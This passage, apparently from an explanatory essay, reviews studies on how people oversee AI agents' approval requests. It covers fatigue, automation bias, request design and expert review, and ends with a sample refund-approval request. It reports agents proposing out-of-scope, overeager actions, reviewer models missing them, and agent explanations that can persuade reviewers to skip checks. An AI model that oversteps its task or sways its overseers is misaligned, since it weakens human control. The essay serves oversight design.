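Model reviewers can also be inconsistent. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. The scope sentences came from the answer key, so they were more complete than most users' instructions would be. They helped the agents even more than the reviewers. Agents that had the sentence from the start proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

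### Why people stop looking

Approval fatigue builds up with the number of requests, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, can affect even the first one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that both apply to people who oversee agents, and that the work also erodes the skills it depends on. They draw on Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice at handling failures as machines do more of the work. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence on lost skills comes from other kinds of automation and AI use. The concern is reasonable, but nobody has yet measured how much a manager's judgement declines after a year of approving an agent's refunds.

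Surveys show that people are partly aware of the problem. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, and 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time. Both figures are self-reported and probably make respondents look more careful than they are.

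Developers who carefully review the code their agents write don't seem to be more careful when approving their agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. This difference could be due to chance.

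Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A company shouldn't expect a talk about past accidents to make its staff review actions closely, though the finding doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

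### Asking less often

If attention runs out, asking a person about everything can be less safe than asking about a few things. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling reviewers who tire, without testing real people. A simplified version is easy to work out. Let s be the share of dangerous actions that reach the person, and d(n) the average chance that the person stops one when there are n requests. The share stopped is then

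s · d(n)

Suppose a session has 200 actions, and a person stops 17 percent of dangerous actions among the first 50 requests and 5 percent after that. If every action goes to the person, they stop (50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) / 200 = 8 percent of dangerous actions. If a filter sends only the 20 riskiest actions, and these include 90 percent of the dangerous ones, the person stops 0.9 × 17% ≈ 15 percent. That is nearly twice as many but still low, so asking less often isn't enough.

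An experiment with 113 people who don't work in software had a similar result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) had them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who decided on all 18 actions blocked 59.6 percent of these seven. When a model handled eight harmless actions and asked about the other ten, participants blocked 53.9 percent, so fewer prompts didn't improve the blocking rate. Eighteen prompts may be too few for fatigue to matter.

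A third group set standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40 percent. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked about actions beyond the task, they approved two thirds.

Some of these approvals were reasonable. Most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, while far fewer let it post publicly that the user was away. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who choose "ask" will look closely when asked.

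### What the request shows

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs for an approval request on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the filename looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

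| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original rule and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last design, the statement explained that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor, but not that this broke the rule. Going from a log to a statement seems to help, but the difference could be due to chance. The improvement over a short description is larger and more convincing, although the better requests took about twice as long to read and people rejected harmless requests slightly more often.

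Even with a short description, these volunteers rejected 45 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6 percent for Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, which gave the volunteers much more reason to be suspicious than a manager who sees one bad refund in 500.

People can't always judge a request from the exact command, because they may not know what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of problems. In 80 reports, actions ran on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

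A diff shows reviewers exactly which lines will change. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to secrets or changes to live systems without close review. This is only an association, and careful people may simply be more likely to read diffs.

None of these studies isolates how an agent's stated reason for an action affects the person reviewing it. A reason can help if it points to something the reviewer can check, but it can also persuade the reviewer to skip the check. Anthropic's classifier did worse on overeager actions when it could see the agent's messages and tool results. People may be persuaded in the same way, so the facts should come before the agent's explanation.

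More information can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) redesigned the display of an agent's steps, and users became more confident, especially when they were wrong. One possible cause was a list of requirements with green check marks, some of which were incorrect.

### Time and expertise

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the available tests didn't catch. Beginners found and fixed the defect in 17 percent of cases, intermediate programmers in 39 percent and advanced programmers in 57 percent. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend is what one would expect. Knowledge of programming mattered, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

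People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so giving people more time wouldn't necessarily help them catch more defects. High confidence didn't mean they had caught the defect, since they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the missed cases that had a rating.

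An obvious failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came in between.

These results help explain why careful expert review is still worthwhile, even though Anthropic's testers added so little. An expert may know the rules that Yang and colleagues had to write into the requests, such as whose files an agent may delete, and can investigate instead of judging only the prompt. If such a reviewer had caught half of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, auto mode and the reviewer together would have stopped about 94 percent. Half is an assumption, because nobody has run Anthropic's test with experts working on their own systems. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial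 checking tasks.

Some evidence suggests that supervision works in other settings too. In 14 of 16 tasks in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people fell for manipulative website designs less often when they supervised an agent. But they had to watch both the agent's written plan and its actions on screen, and some missed actions while switching between the two.

Careful expert review of the refund means giving the decision to a manager who knows how duplicate charges happen and has few enough requests to spend several minutes on this one.

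### A request for the manager

The studies suggest a request along these lines:

| Part | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Pay $4,800.00 to the account ending 0418 for order 5512 |
| Rule | Refunds above $1,000 need a manager's approval |
| Combined effect | This returns the second of two charges and sends it to an account that was added on 9 March |
| Evidence | Links to both charges and to the account change |
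| Not covered | Your approval does not confirm the account; an employee must still phone the customer |
| Agent's view | "One order, two charges" (from the billing agent, unverified) |
| Answers | Approve; reject this payment; reject any refund on this order; ask a question |

The first five parts should come from the company's databases and policy system, so that a mistake by billing can't change them. The line on what the approval doesn't cover is meant to stop a later agent or automated reviewer from treating it as permission to pay. There are two kinds of rejection because Salerno and colleagues recommend separating a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach. Without that distinction, billing might respond to a rejection by proposing $4,700.

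The company can also test its managers, much as Anthropic tested its testers, by occasionally inserting a request with a known fault, such as two charges that belong to different orders. The payment software must refuse to carry out the test request even if a manager approves it. If managers catch only one in ten of these faults, the company should send them fewer requests or improve the requests before it relies on their approval for a $4,800 payment.
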